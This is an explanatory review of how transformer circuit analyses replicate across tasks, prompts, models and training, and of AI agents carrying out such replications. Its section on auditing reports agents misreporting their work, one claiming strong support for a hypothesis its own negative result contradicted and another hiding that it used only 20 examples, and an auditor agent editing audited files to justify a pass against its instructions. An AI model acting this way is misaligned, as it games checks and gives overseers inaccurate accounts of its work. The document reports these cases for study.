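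The researcher can then ablate the shared heads to test whether they matter because they copy information. If they do, removing them should damage performance on the surname task and leave greater-than mostly intact. Heads whose removal damages all three tasks are probably doing something more general, and it would be a mistake to call them a copying circuit even if their attention patterns suggest copying.

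## What replications on new tasks, prompts and models have found

If two tasks share a circuit, a researcher who understands it on one task should be able to predict how the model will respond to an intervention on the other. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Jack Merullo, Carsten Eickhoff and Ellie Pavlick tested this by reproducing the IOI circuit in a larger model, looking for it in a second task, and using it to correct the model's mistakes on that task.

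### The IOI circuit in GPT-2 medium

GPT-2 small did badly on the second task, Colored Objects, so Merullo and colleagues used GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers of 16 heads. They therefore had to find the IOI circuit again in this model before comparing the tasks.

On 1,000 IOI prompts, the model always scored the right name above the wrong one. Path patching traced this behavior back through the same stages as in GPT-2 small: mover heads such as 15.14, 16.15 and 18.5, then three inhibition heads in layers 12 and 13, then induction and duplicate token heads. The paper lists the third inhibition head as 13.13 in most places and 13.14 in others, so anyone reusing the circuit will need to check which is correct.

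The negative mover head, 19.1, attends to the second mention of the repeated name and lowers that name's score, which helps the model, whereas the negative mover heads in GPT-2 small lower the score of the right name. Head 19.1 contributed more to the logit difference than any other head. The heads that influence where it attends are mostly different from those that influence the ordinary movers. Even if a tool correctly showed that 19.1 lowers the score of whatever it attends to, a researcher could still wrongly conclude from GPT-2 small that the head makes the model worse at IOI.

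### The Colored Objects circuit

Each Colored Objects question lists three objects on a table, such as a green bowl, a red pen and a brown leash, and asks for the colour of one of them. A solved example before the question shows the model that it should answer with a colour. Merullo and colleagues used 17 objects and eight colours, all single tokens, and never repeated an object or a colour within a question. Their counterfactual prompts asked about a different object from the same list.

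GPT-2 medium always answered with one of the three colours in the question, but it chose the right one only 49.6% of the time. That accuracy is low for a circuit analysis, but the errors were useful.

Both tasks require the model to detect a repeated word and copy another word from earlier in the prompt. In IOI, the repeated word is the one the model should not copy, while in Colored Objects it is the object in the question and identifies which word to copy.

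| Stage | IOI | Colored Objects |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting the repeated word | Induction and duplicate token heads | Largely the same heads, including 6.4 and 9.3 |
| Steering the movers | Inhibition heads 12.3, 13.4 and 13.13 | Content gatherer heads 11.6, 11.7 and 12.15 |
| Copying the answer | Mover heads, helped by 19.1 | Mostly the same movers, led by 15.14 (28% of the logit difference) and 16.15 (13%) |

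The content gatherers, the three heads in the blocking experiment described earlier, bring information about the question to the end of the prompt. That experiment reduced accuracy almost to chance, and replacing the heads' output with zeros had a similar effect.

The inhibition heads were also active in Colored Objects, but they did not help the model answer. They attended to all three colours and to the answer in the solved example, without favouring the wrong colours. Replacing their output with counterfactual values improved the logit difference by 1–3%. Head 19.1 spent most of its attention on the first token of the prompt, which often means a head is doing nothing.

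### What the 78% overlap measures

The two circuits share 25 heads. Four heads appear only in the IOI circuit (the three inhibition heads and 19.1), and three appear only in the Colored Objects circuit (the content gatherers). That makes 32 heads, and 25/32 is 78%, so the figure is a Jaccard index, the measure Li and Subramani used when they found high overlap between unrelated tasks.

Two random sets of 29 and 28 heads from the model's 384 would share about two. Unrelated tasks provide a stricter baseline, and Merullo and colleagues analysed two: greater-than and naming a country's capital. The greater-than circuit shares three heads with IOI and four with Colored Objects. The capitals circuit shares four with both, all of them movers, as expected if movers copy whatever kind of answer the task needs. Counting only attention heads, these overlaps give Jaccard indices of 9% to 13%. This is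 good evidence that the 78% overlap does not just reflect heads that matter for every task, although the two extra analyses were smaller, with about 200 prompts each.

The exact percentage depends on the cut-off of 2% of heads per stage. Merullo and colleagues chose this cut-off after seeing the results because it was the lowest that included all the heads they had identified for both tasks. They describe measuring overlap as a difficult problem that they haven't solved.

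They also chose Colored Objects because its strategy looked similar to IOI's. The result shows that two tasks can share most of their heads, but we should not expect a typical pair to share 78%.

A single percentage also doesn't show where the circuits differ. The seven unshared heads include every head that steers the movers, so the tasks share the beginning and end of the process but have different middle stages.

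### Using one circuit to repair another

The model always narrowed the answer down to three colours but often chose the wrong one. In IOI, the inhibition heads help choose between candidates, so these errors suggested testing whether the heads could do the same for colours. If they could, giving them the right signal should improve the answers.

Merullo and colleagues forced the three inhibition heads and head 19.1 to divide their attention equally between the two wrong colours, then let the rest of the model run normally.

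| Heads forced to attend to the wrong colours | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Head 19.1 | 78.1% |
| The three inhibition heads | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

The intervention caused no new mistakes. It also changed the mover heads' behaviour as the IOI circuit predicts. On the 496 prompts the model had already answered correctly, the movers' attention to the wrong colours fell by 8.7% on average, while their attention to the right colour rose by 2.7%. Their direct contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. Across all heads outside the intervention, those that had mattered most as movers beforehand tended to gain the most (rank correlation of 0.69).

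This result is stronger evidence of a shared mechanism than the overlap in heads, because the two tasks could share 25 heads that did something different in each. If the inhibition heads worked only on names, or the mover heads ignored them outside IOI, forcing the inhibition heads' attention onto colours should not have had this effect. The prediction also concerned heads that Merullo and colleagues had not intervened on.

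Repairing the inhibition heads tests the circuit better than repairing head 19.1. Head 19.1 lowers the score of whatever it attends to, so making it attend to the wrong answers should help with or without the rest of the circuit. The inhibition heads work mainly by changing where the mover heads attend. One of them, 12.3, also acts on the output directly, but not strongly enough to explain the improvement.

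The main limitation is that the researchers had to know which colour was right to direct the heads to the two wrong ones. The 93.7% result therefore shows that the later heads can use a correct inhibition signal, but not that GPT-2 medium can produce one for this task. Merullo and colleagues speculate that it can't, because the information about which object the question refers to may not be ready in time. The content gatherers are in layers 11 and 12, and the inhibition heads that would need their information are in layers 12 and 13.

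Forcing random heads in the same layers to attend to the wrong colours would be a useful further control. If many of them also raised accuracy, the result would be weaker evidence about the inhibition heads in particular.

### The same comparison in larger models

Merullo and colleagues also took a preliminary look at the two larger GPT-2 models, patching only the heads' direct effects on the output. The ten most important heads for IOI and the ten most important for Colored Objects had five in common in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL.

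Five of GPT-2 XL's top ten IOI heads behaved the same way on Colored Objects prompts, four as movers and one as a negative mover, but they weren't among the most important heads there. Larger models have more heads that can perform the same function, so different tasks may rely on different ones. Comparing top-ten lists is also a stricter test in larger models, because ten heads are 2.6% of GPT-2 medium's total but 0.8% of GPT-2 XL's. It is therefore a poor way to decide whether a circuit has replicated in a larger model.

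### IOI prompts that should break the algorithm

In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Jatin Nainani, Sankaran Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on prompts where the IOI algorithm should fail because it discards repeated names. Their DoubleIO format inserts "Mary was happy" before John gives the drink, so both names occur twice and the algorithm has no name left to output. TripleIO adds another sentence about Mary, so a model that suppressed the most frequent name would answer "John".

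Nainani and colleagues generated 200 prompts of each kind and measured the logit difference in favour of the right name, "Mary" in this example:

| Prompt format | Whole model | Original IOI circuit | Circuit with added connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
| DoubleIO | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| TripleIO | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The model did worse on the new formats but still preferred the right name. At a logit difference of 2.12, the right name is about eight times as likely as the wrong one. More surprisingly, the original circuit did better than the whole model, scoring 2.6 times as high on TripleIO.

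The ablation caused this. The published circuit detects repeated names only at the second "John", since no other name repeats in ordinary IOI prompts. When Nainani and colleagues ran the circuit alone, they ablated everything else, including the connections that would have detected the second "Mary". The circuit therefore detected only the repeated "John" and always suppressed that name, which was the wrong answer. They call this "S2 Hacking", after the label S2 for the second mention of the subject.

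Individual heads show the same effect. In the full model, the S-inhibition head 8.6 attends about equally to the second "Mary" and the second "John" on DoubleIO. In the isolated circuit, it attends more than twice as much to "John" as to "Mary". This problem can't arise when only one name repeats, so the circuit's faithfulness of about 0.9 on ordinary IOI prompts didn't reveal it. A connection that a tool correctly leaves out for one prompt format may be essential for another.

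Nainani and colleagues then restored the connections from the extra mentions of "Mary". The circuit became worse at the task but closer to the model, recovering 77% of the model's logit difference on DoubleIO and 79% on TripleIO. It kept the same 26 heads but grew from 110 connections to 120 on DoubleIO and 130 on TripleIO. The researchers also searched for additional name movers but found no other head with a substantial direct effect.

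The 100% overlap in heads partly results from the method, which started from the old circuit and added connections to it. But patching also gave independent evidence that the model reuses the heads, since the original name movers and S-inhibition heads again had the largest effects on their respective targets.

The list of heads generalized better than the description of the algorithm. An algorithm that discards every repeated name can't explain why the model prefers "Mary" when both names repeat. Part of the explanation is that two S-inhibition heads, 7.3 and 7.9, attend mainly to the second "John" even in the whole model. Nobody has yet established why. They may favour the more recent repeat, which is always "John" in these prompts. Prompts that mention "Mary" again after the second "John" would test this.

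Nainani and colleagues also found that both the model and the new circuit do better when "Mary" comes before "John" at the start of the prompt. They traced this to the previous token head 2.2, which responds mostly to whichever name comes first. A test set that always used the same order would therefore make the model look better or worse at the task than it is.

### Circuits across training and model size

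A model's circuits could change during training. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) studied this in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, using Pythia, a family of open models with copies saved at 154 points in training. They used EAP-IG to look for circuits in models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, over 300 billion tokens of training. The four tasks were IOI, greater-than, choosing a pronoun to match a name, and choosing a verb to match its subject. For each task, they took the smallest circuit they could find that recovered at least 80% of the model's performance.

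The heads in a circuit kept changing after the model had learned the task. In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Head 5.9 lost its role as a successor head, which raises the score of the next item in a sequence, such as "12" after "11". Head 11.0 took on more of that role at about the same time. Performance hardly changed, so copies of the same model saved at different points in training can do a task about equally well with different heads.

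To find out whether the algorithm had changed too, Tigges and colleagues divided the IOI circuit into three steps and scored each one:

step score = effect of the heads that fit the expected role / effect of all heads that could act at that step

If patching all the heads that directly affect the output changed the logit difference by 3.0 in total, and heads that copy or suppress names accounted for 2.4 of this, the score would be 80%. The score doesn't depend on which particular heads these are, so one head can take over from another without lowering it.

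The score for the output step stayed above 70%, and the scores for the inhibition and repetition steps were generally above 50%. None shifted sharply when heads changed roles. The scores were also high in the larger models, up to 2.8 billion parameters. The models differed somewhat by size, since Pythia-160M was the only one that did not use duplicate token heads.

These scores are good evidence that the outline of the algorithm persists, but the details could still differ. At a score of 50%, half of the effect comes from heads that don't fit any expected role. The test for the repetition step is also lenient, because any head with an above-average induction or duplicate token score passes. The IOI results come from only 70 prompts, and all the Pythia models share a design and training data, which could make their circuits unusually similar.

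Tigges and colleagues found that the Pythia heads that suppress names help with IOI, because they lower the score of the repeated name. Head 19.1 does the same in GPT-2 medium. In GPT-2 small, however, the negative name movers make the model worse at IOI. This may be a peculiarity of that model, but three examples are too few to be confident.

Replicators can also expect larger circuits in larger models. The number of components in the IOI circuit had a correlation of 0.72 with model size, so a tool that returns many more than 26 heads for IOI in a larger model isn't necessarily including irrelevant ones.

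### Closely related tasks in one small model

IOI and Colored Objects are only loosely related. In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025) studied ten simple string operations and knew exactly how the operations were related to each other. For example, "copy" returns the string unchanged, "repeat" returns it twice, "reverse" returns it backwards, and "swap" exchanges its first and last symbols. They trained a 58-million-parameter model on all ten and searched for a circuit for each. Their method learns which individual activations it can replace with averages while keeping the output the same. On four models compiled with Tracr, it recovered every neuron of the known circuits.

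Most pairs of circuits had a Jaccard index between 0.20 and 0.30. Among the operations on a single string, "reverse" and "swap" overlapped most, at 0.42. Each of these circuits uses 16% of the model's activations, so two random sets of that size would have an index of about 0.09. "Append" and "prepend", which join two strings in different orders, had a slightly higher index of 0.46, but their circuits are more than twice as large, and random sets of those sizes would have an index of about 0.22.

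Mondorf and colleagues also ran each circuit on the other tasks, and the results often didn't match the overlap:

| Circuits | Jaccard index | Accuracy on the other task |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse and swap | 0.42 | Reverse circuit on "swap": 1%; swap circuit on "reverse": 27% |
| Repeat and copy | 0.27 | Repeat circuit on "copy": 90%; copy circuit on "repeat": 0% |

The repeat circuit can copy a string, even though it overlaps less with the copy circuit than the reverse circuit does with the swap circuit. The copy circuit can't repeat a string. This makes sense, because repeating a string involves copying it and then starting again, which copying alone doesn't require.

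A circuit can also seem to transfer because two tasks have mostly the same output. The copy circuit had a faithfulness of 0.64 on "swap" over the whole string. But the two operations differ only at the ends of the string, where the circuit's faithfulness was 0.01 because it was still copying. A replication on a related task should therefore report results separately for cases where the old and new tasks require different answers.

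Mondorf and colleagues combined circuits by keeping every activation that was in either one. On "echo", which returns the string with its last symbol doubled, the repeat circuit got 6%, the reverse circuit got 0%, and the combined circuit got 78%. This suggests that parts of the model can work in new combinations. But the combined circuit did not keep both original abilities, since it got 10% on "reverse", compared with 96% for the reverse circuit alone. It also kept more of the model than either original circuit, so a fair comparison would add random activations to one of the originals until it was as large as the combined circuit.

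### Does one task have one circuit?

Most circuit searches average their scores over all the prompts and return a single circuit. This would combine different mechanisms if the model used one for some prompts and another for the rest. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested this by deliberately mixing prompts from two tasks. One was addition. The other was entity binding, in which the prompt lists which object is in which box, and the model has to name the object in a particular box. They found circuits in Llama 3.1 8B with EAP-IG, keeping the top 5% of connections, and measured faithfulness on each task:

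| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit from the mixed prompts was at least as good as the specialised ones. Of its connections, 28% were in both specialised circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity binding circuit, and 2% in neither. Its faithfulness did not show that it was mostly two circuits put together.

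Rai and colleagues then looked for the same problem within single tasks. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the wording, complexity or subject matter. The IOI variants used two or three people, active or passive sentences, and names or single letters. They found a separate circuit for each variant and tested 136 pairs of variants, in GPT-2 small and two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In 43 pairs, each circuit also worked on the other variant. In 86 pairs, only one of the two circuits did, and in seven pairs neither did. None of the seven IOI pairs in GPT-2 small transferred in both directions.

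A circuit can fail on a new format even if the model uses the same heads, because the new format may need different connections between them. Nainani and colleagues found the same 26 heads behind every IOI format they tried in GPT-2 small, but the original circuit no longer matched the model on DoubleIO and TripleIO. Their finding that the heads are shared therefore need not conflict with the result above.

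The transfer test would have missed even that mismatch. Rai and colleagues counted a transfer as a failure only if the circuit from another variant scored well below the tested variant's own circuit, so a circuit that scored far too high, like the IOI circuit on TripleIO, would pass.

A failed transfer doesn't prove that the model uses different mechanisms. Rai and colleagues allowed for chance variation in the test prompts, but the search itself can also return a different circuit when it starts from different prompts. Repeating the search on new samples of the same variant would show how often that alone causes a failure. The one-way transfers may mean that one mechanism contains the other, as "repeat" seems to contain "copy", or only that the two overlap.

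The most convincing evidence comes from entity binding. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the circuit for the first object in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on prompts about that object but only 0.27 on prompts about the eighth. The further apart two positions were, the less their circuits overlapped and the worse they transferred, a pattern that random variation between searches would be unlikely to produce.

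As a remedy, Rai and colleagues sorted the prompts into groups before searching for circuits. They scored every connection on each prompt, grouped prompts with similar scores, and ran an ordinary search on each group. This separated prompts from different tasks perfectly but worked less well within a task. In four of the seven pairs of variants that had failed in both directions, the groups' circuits clearly specialised in different variants, and in a fifth they did so more weakly. Random groups showed a division in two of the seven. For the other pairs, grouping was not consistently better than chance. The groups suggest where mechanisms may differ, but these suggestions still need to be tested by intervention.

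### Same components, same algorithm or same behaviour

When researchers replicate a circuit analysis on a new task, prompt format or model, they may find that the same components do the same job, that other components carry out the same algorithm, or that a different algorithm produces the same behaviour. Each result has different implications for the interpretability tool being tested.

| Outcome | Example | How it looks in a comparison of components | Further test |
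|---|---|---|---|
| Same components | Name movers on IOI and DoubleIO | High overlap | Check that an unrelated task gives low overlap, and that each component has the same effect |
| Same algorithm, different components | IOI in Pythia-160M at different points in training | Low overlap | Score each step by what the heads do |
| Another algorithm | Possibly entity binding for early and late items in a list | Low or moderate overlap | Use prompts on which the two algorithms would give different answers |

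Finding the same components is the easiest result to credit to the tool, as long as the tool doesn't return those components for every task. That result is weaker evidence of what the components do. For example, someone who carried the label "negative name mover" over to head 19.1 in GPT-2 medium would identify the kind of head correctly but misjudge its effect on IOI.

When the algorithm has moved to other components, scoring a tool against the old list understates its accuracy. For example, if a tool correctly found the new name movers in Pythia-160M after head 4.6 had lost its role, it would be marked down for omitting 4.6. Step scores like those of Tigges and colleagues avoid this problem. To rule out a fault in the tool, the researcher can also patch the new heads exactly and check that they have the effects the tool reported.

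Whether two circuits use the same algorithm depends on how precisely the researcher describes it. IOI and Colored Objects share an algorithm if the description is "use a repeated word to decide what to copy", but not if it also specifies whether the repeated word attracts or repels the mover heads' attention. Merullo and colleagues call the two processes remarkably similar. This is fair for the detection and copying stages but less so for the steering between them. Comparing the circuits one step at a time is more informative. For each step, the researcher can swap the information it is supposed to carry, such as which word is repeated, and check whether the later heads respond in the same way in both circuits.

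A different algorithm is the hardest outcome to tell apart from a faulty tool, because both produce an unfamiliar list of components. The old and new algorithms both give the right answer on ordinary prompts, so the researcher needs prompts on which they give different answers. DoubleIO, for example, showed that the model does not simply discard every repeated name, even though the usual heads were still active. If the model's answers on such prompts fit the new circuit and not the old one, the tool has probably found a real difference. If they fit neither, the tool may have merged several mechanisms, and the researcher should search each kind of prompt separately before concluding that the tool is faulty.

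## Replications carried out by AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that can call software tools, read the results and decide what to do next. With circuit-analysis tools, an agent can choose the prompts, run the patches and write up its findings with little human help. To learn whether those findings can be trusted, researchers have tested agents on published circuits, where the answer is known. A circuit paper lists the heads and gives each group a role, so an agent's answer is easy to check.

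In some tests, the agent receives the components of a circuit and has to explain what each one does. In others, it receives a goal and a hypothesis, and has to plan the experiments, write the code, find the circuit and produce a report.

### Explaining the components of known circuits

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the components of six published circuits. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model from Anthropic, and had no web access.

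| Model | Task | Published groups | Attention heads | MLP blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | IOI | 6 | 18 | 0 |
| GPT-2 small | Greater-than | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| GPT-2 small | Acronyms | 3 | 8 | 0 |
| GPT-2 medium | Colored Objects | 3 | 27 | 0 |
| Pythia-160M | IOI | 7 | 14 | 0 |
| LLaMA-7B | Entity tracking (which object is in which box) | 4 | 64 | 0 |

The first row leaves out the eight backup name movers.

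For each component, the agent started with 20 prompts and some precomputed results. It could write new prompts, patch activations, read attention weights and apply the logit lens, which converts a component's output directly into scores for the next token. In each round it read the latest results, proposed several hypotheses and chose the next experiments. It averaged 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls per component. Claude then sorted the finished descriptions into groups without running more experiments.

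Haklay and colleagues compared the agent's answers with the published ones in three ways. The two might group heads differently. For example, a paper might describe heads A, B and C as copying names and heads D and E as detecting repeats, while the agent groups A with B, and C with D and E.

1. Component functionality accuracy is the share of components whose individual descriptions match the right published role. Another model, GPT-5, reads each description and picks the role that fits best.
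2. Cluster functionality accuracy applies the same test to the description of each group. If GPT-5 matches the agent's groups to copying and detecting, the role is right for both members of the first group and two of the three in the second. The average is 83%.
3. Component assignment accuracy ignores the descriptions. It pairs the agent's groups with the published ones so that they overlap as much as possible, then counts the components in the right place, which is four out of five here, or 80%.

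The agent scored fairly well on these measures but usually fell short of a perfect match. A much simpler one-shot baseline did about as well. In it, Claude Opus 4.1 received a fixed set of tool results, with counterfactual prompts chosen at random, and wrote its description in a single pass.

The agent's extra experiments may have added little, or the measures may have missed what they added. When the agent studied head 9.9 in the IOI circuit, it tested whether the head also worked with verbs other than giving, with three people in the sentence, and with the names in a different order. A description that had passed those tests would get the same score as a lucky first guess.

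### What a match with the published answer can hide

The published answer may be doubtful. Tigges and colleagues called head 2.6 in Pythia-160M a previous token head, but the agent's experiments did not consistently show that pattern. Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 examples from the Pile, a large collection of text, and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. That is far above chance in all but very short passages, so the label has some basis, and the head may behave more regularly on IOI prompts. But an agent that rejected the label would lose a mark for a defensible answer.

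The entity tracking circuit has a similar problem on a larger scale. Its published description groups 40 heads as "value fetchers", which supposedly attend to the right object and copy it. Haklay and colleagues tested all 40 on 500 examples. Only 12 attended most to the right object in more than half of the examples. Head 15.5 did so in 90% of them and head 14.13 in 2%. When they applied the logit lens to head 24.5, the top prediction was one of the wrong objects in 66% of cases.

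The agent may also be able to reproduce the published answer from memory. Haklay and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.1 to describe the IOI circuit without tools, giving it the circuit's name and one example sentence. It correctly listed all 16 heads in five of the seven classes, but added two wrong heads to the duplicate token heads. GPT-5, the judge, also reproduced parts of the circuit from memory.

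The agent's memorisation was not obvious from its ordinary work. It never mentioned recognising the task, and most of its descriptions used different terms from the original paper. Its answers also contained mistakes, which might suggest that it was working from the evidence. Reading an agent's transcript is therefore a weak test for memorisation.

An agent can also make a good guess at how a circuit works without remembering anything about it. When asked about entity tracking, Claude replied that it had no specific information about such a circuit. It then said that one would have to link objects to boxes, find the box in the question and copy that box's object, which broadly agrees with the published account.

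Some of the answer keys are easy to guess. In the greater-than circuit, one published group contains all the attention heads and the other contains all the MLP blocks, so an agent that sorted components by type would get a perfect assignment score without running an experiment. For entity tracking, an agent that labeled all 64 heads as value fetchers would be right about 40 of them. A study that reports an agent's accuracy should also report what such simple rules would score.

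A lenient match can also hide an error. In one run, the agent concluded that head 9.9 identifies the person who is not acting and promotes that name. GPT-5 could reasonably match this to "name mover". But in the published circuit, the S-inhibition heads supply the information about which name to avoid, and 9.9 copies whatever it attends to. Because the agent studied each head separately, it could easily attribute to one head a choice that depends on other heads.

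### Scrambling the agent's evidence

To find out how far Claude relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the tool results on IOI and watched the accuracy. They shuffled each set of results at random and mixed it with the real one:

result shown = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

The agent sees the real result at α = 0 and only the shuffled one at α = 1. Both the agent and the one-shot baseline did much worse once α rose above 0.7. The noise should make little difference if they were reciting the published circuit, so memory alone cannot explain their scores.

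At lower noise levels, accuracy hardly changed. This could be due to memory, or because the real pattern was still visible. Suppose a head gives 0.8 of its attention to "Mary" and the shuffle moves that weight to another word. At α = 0.5, "Mary" and the other word each get about 0.4. If the shuffle differs between prompts, the false peak moves while the real one stays on "Mary", so a careful reader could still find the real one by comparing several prompts. At α = 0.8, the real peak falls to about 0.16 and the false one rises to about 0.64.

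The experiment doesn't show that the agent could have explained the circuit without prior knowledge. The agent was instructed to base its conclusions only on experimental results, so it might have followed scrambled evidence even if it remembered the right answer. Memory might also have helped it interpret the unscrambled evidence. Testing whether the agent needs prior knowledge would require a circuit the model has never read about.

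The instructions also made it hard to report a null result. They required a final hypothesis that covered most of the prompts, and the later grouping step required every component to be assigned to a group. If the data were pure noise, the best answer would be that no role was apparent, and a test of agents should reward that answer.

### Scoring groups by swapping weights

Haklay and colleagues also proposed a measure that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's output. A head has one set of weights that determines where it attends (its query and key matrices) and another that determines what it copies (its value and output matrices). They swapped each set separately for every pair of heads in a circuit, on 40 prompts, and defined

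distance = ½ × (√JSD after swapping the first set + √JSD after swapping the second set)

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetrical relative of KL divergence, between the model's predictions before and after the swap.

They then used these distances to score a grouping. Each head's silhouette score is (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is its average distance to the other heads in its group and b is its average distance to the nearest other group. The score is close to 1 if the head is much closer to its own group than to any other, and negative if it is closer to another group. The table gives the average over all heads.

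| Task | Random groups | Published groups | Agent, average run | Agent, best run | One-shot, average run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 | −0.08 |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Colored Objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Entity tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | −0.09 |

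The published groups always scored better than random ones, so the measure detects something real. Groupings that agreed more with the published ones also tended to score better. This tendency was clear for IOI in GPT-2 small (a rank correlation of 0.74) but absent for Pythia-160M (0.03).

The scores are low in absolute terms, even for the published groups. This could mean that those groups are loose, as the value fetchers seem to be, or that swapping weights is a crude test of similarity. Two heads that barely affect the output will look alike whatever they do, because swapping them changes little. A head's weights may also work badly in another layer, where the residual stream is different. The measure tests only the grouping, so an agent that put the three name movers together but called them "verb detectors" would get a full score. Haklay and colleagues present the measure as a proof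 of concept, which seems right. Its most practical use is to choose between runs of the same agent, since the runs varied a lot.

### Auditing complete replications

An agent that carries out a whole replication can go wrong in more ways than one that only describes components. In February 2026, Bai and colleagues audited 30 projects. Ten were replications by agents, including IOI, greater-than, acronyms and docstrings. Another ten were agents' attempts at open questions, such as how a model represents sarcasm, and people wrote the other ten. For the replications, the agent received the goal, the hypothesis and some suggested methods, and had to produce a plan, working code, a guide to the code and a report.

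Bai and colleagues built an automated auditor, MechEvalAgent, on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Its pass-or-fail checklist has three parts:

- Coherence covers whether the conclusions match the results, whether the code follows the plan, and whether the project did what its instructions asked.
- Reproducibility covers whether the code runs and is correct. The auditor also repeats the experiment in a new session with the plan and code but without the report, so that it can't copy the reported numbers. A separate agent then compares the results, allowing a difference of 5%.
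- Generalisability needs only one successful example on a new model and one on new data, plus one on a similar task if the project proposes a new method.

Reproducibility was the most common problem, but 80% of the projects also failed at least one coherence check. All 20 agent projects lacked adequate error bars or significance tests, compared with four of the ten human ones. In 23% of projects, important choices or conclusions lacked sufficient justification. Overall, however, the agents' replications passed 75.0% of checks and the human-written projects passed 78.9%, so sloppy research code is not unique to agents. One human project lacked the code for two of its published analyses, and another included a notebook file that would not open.

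The most striking error was in the IOI replication. The agent ran its circuit alone and divided the average logit difference by the whole model's. The result was −4.2%, so on average the circuit slightly preferred the wrong name. Yet the agent concluded in its report that the evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis. It had completed all five steps of its plan, so it would have passed an audit that checked only for completed steps. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent may have relied on its memory of the published result. That is plausible, but a general tendency to report success would also explain the conclusion.

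In the acronym replication, the agent reported a correlation of 0.66 for its circuit, but its code had used only the first 20 examples. The report did not mention this, so a reader could not have known what the correlation measured, and the human reviewer missed the problem. The auditor followed the instructions, used the whole dataset, and got 0.72 in all three of its runs. Since the whole dataset gave a better score, the agent had not picked examples that raised its result.

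A third case shows why the effect of ablating a circuit should be compared with that of a matched random ablation. An agent studying how models handle unanswerable questions claimed that the circuit it had found was important, although removing it had only 0.73 times the effect of removing random components.

### How far to trust the auditor

Three of the researchers checked the auditor by applying the same checklists themselves, one person per project. On the replications, their verdicts agreed with the auditor's 86.4% of the time. Chance would account for much of this agreement, since two judges who each passed 75% of items at random would agree on about 63%. Agreement was much lower on some items, such as whether code was redundant (30–40%).

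The auditor found 67 of the 87 failures that the reviewers found, and reported 51 more. Those 51 warrant some caution because Bai and colleagues ran the auditor three times on each project and counted a failure if any run reported one. Three runs find more real problems than one, but also produce more false alarms. Some of the additional findings are clearly right, like the 20 examples.

When the auditor could not access the code or was not allowed to run it, its agreement with the reviewers fell to about 45%, mostly because it marked too many items as failed. The full version of the auditor took under half an hour on an agent's project, while the reviewers averaged 2.2 hours across all projects.

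In early tests, MechEvalAgent sometimes edited the files it was auditing to justify a pass, even though its instructions forbade this. When told to copy and rerun code exactly, it sometimes changed the code or ran only parts of it. In response, Bai and colleagues restricted its access to files and tracked every change.

### Results with newer agents

Later studies have used more capable models and guarded better against memorisation. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, June 2026) tested four models on 84 small transformers from InterpBench, whose circuits are known by construction. The study left out IOI because the agents might remember it. The agents had to tag each of 163 components with one of five roles, describe the component's function, and work out what task each circuit performs.

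They also tried three of the models on a circuit that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers. The paper describing that circuit appeared after the models' reported training cutoffs.

| Model behind the agent | Correct role tags | Correct task descriptions | Code runs without errors | Quality of planned tests (0–2) | Correct roles in Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 63% | 52% | 1.71 | 6 of 10 |
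| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 75% | 93% | 1.24 | 8 of 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 83% | 80% | 1.41 | 1 of 10 |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 67% | 25% | 62% | 0.71 | not tested |

The tag scores look less impressive given that 72 of the 163 components have the same tag, so always choosing it would score 44%. The descriptions are a harder test, and the best model scored only 0.59 out of 1 on them.

The three strongest models usually formed hypotheses that fit their observations but had more trouble testing them. GPT-5.4 planned the best tests, but nearly half of its code failed. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the best descriptions for the small models and the worst for Llama-3-8B, where it often treated a component as a cause of the answer only because its output correlated with the answer. Success on built circuits may therefore not reliably predict performance on ordinary models, although one circuit with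 ten components is limited evidence.

Khan and colleagues also ran Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 31 of the tasks, without prescribing a procedure. It described the tasks as accurately as their own structured agent did, but grading only the final descriptions would not have shown how it reached them. It intervened on the model in only 15 cases, relied on observation alone in 12, and in four worked out the task from the examples without loading the model.

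Agents from the summer of 2026 show a similar weakness on a related task. In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) asked ten agents to find the sparse autoencoder feature in Gemma-2-9B-IT that best represents a concept such as Portuguese text. The agents had no network access and never saw the evaluation texts. Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 5 did best overall, scoring 65.8 and 65.4 points, compared with 85.6 for features chosen by experts. The best agent nearly matched the experts when features were tested on distinguishing texts about the concept from other texts (92.9 against 98.9). The best score was much lower than the experts' (31.5 against 57.8) when the test was whether strengthening the feature changed what the model wrote. Tan and colleagues also found that agents often misread their own measurements.

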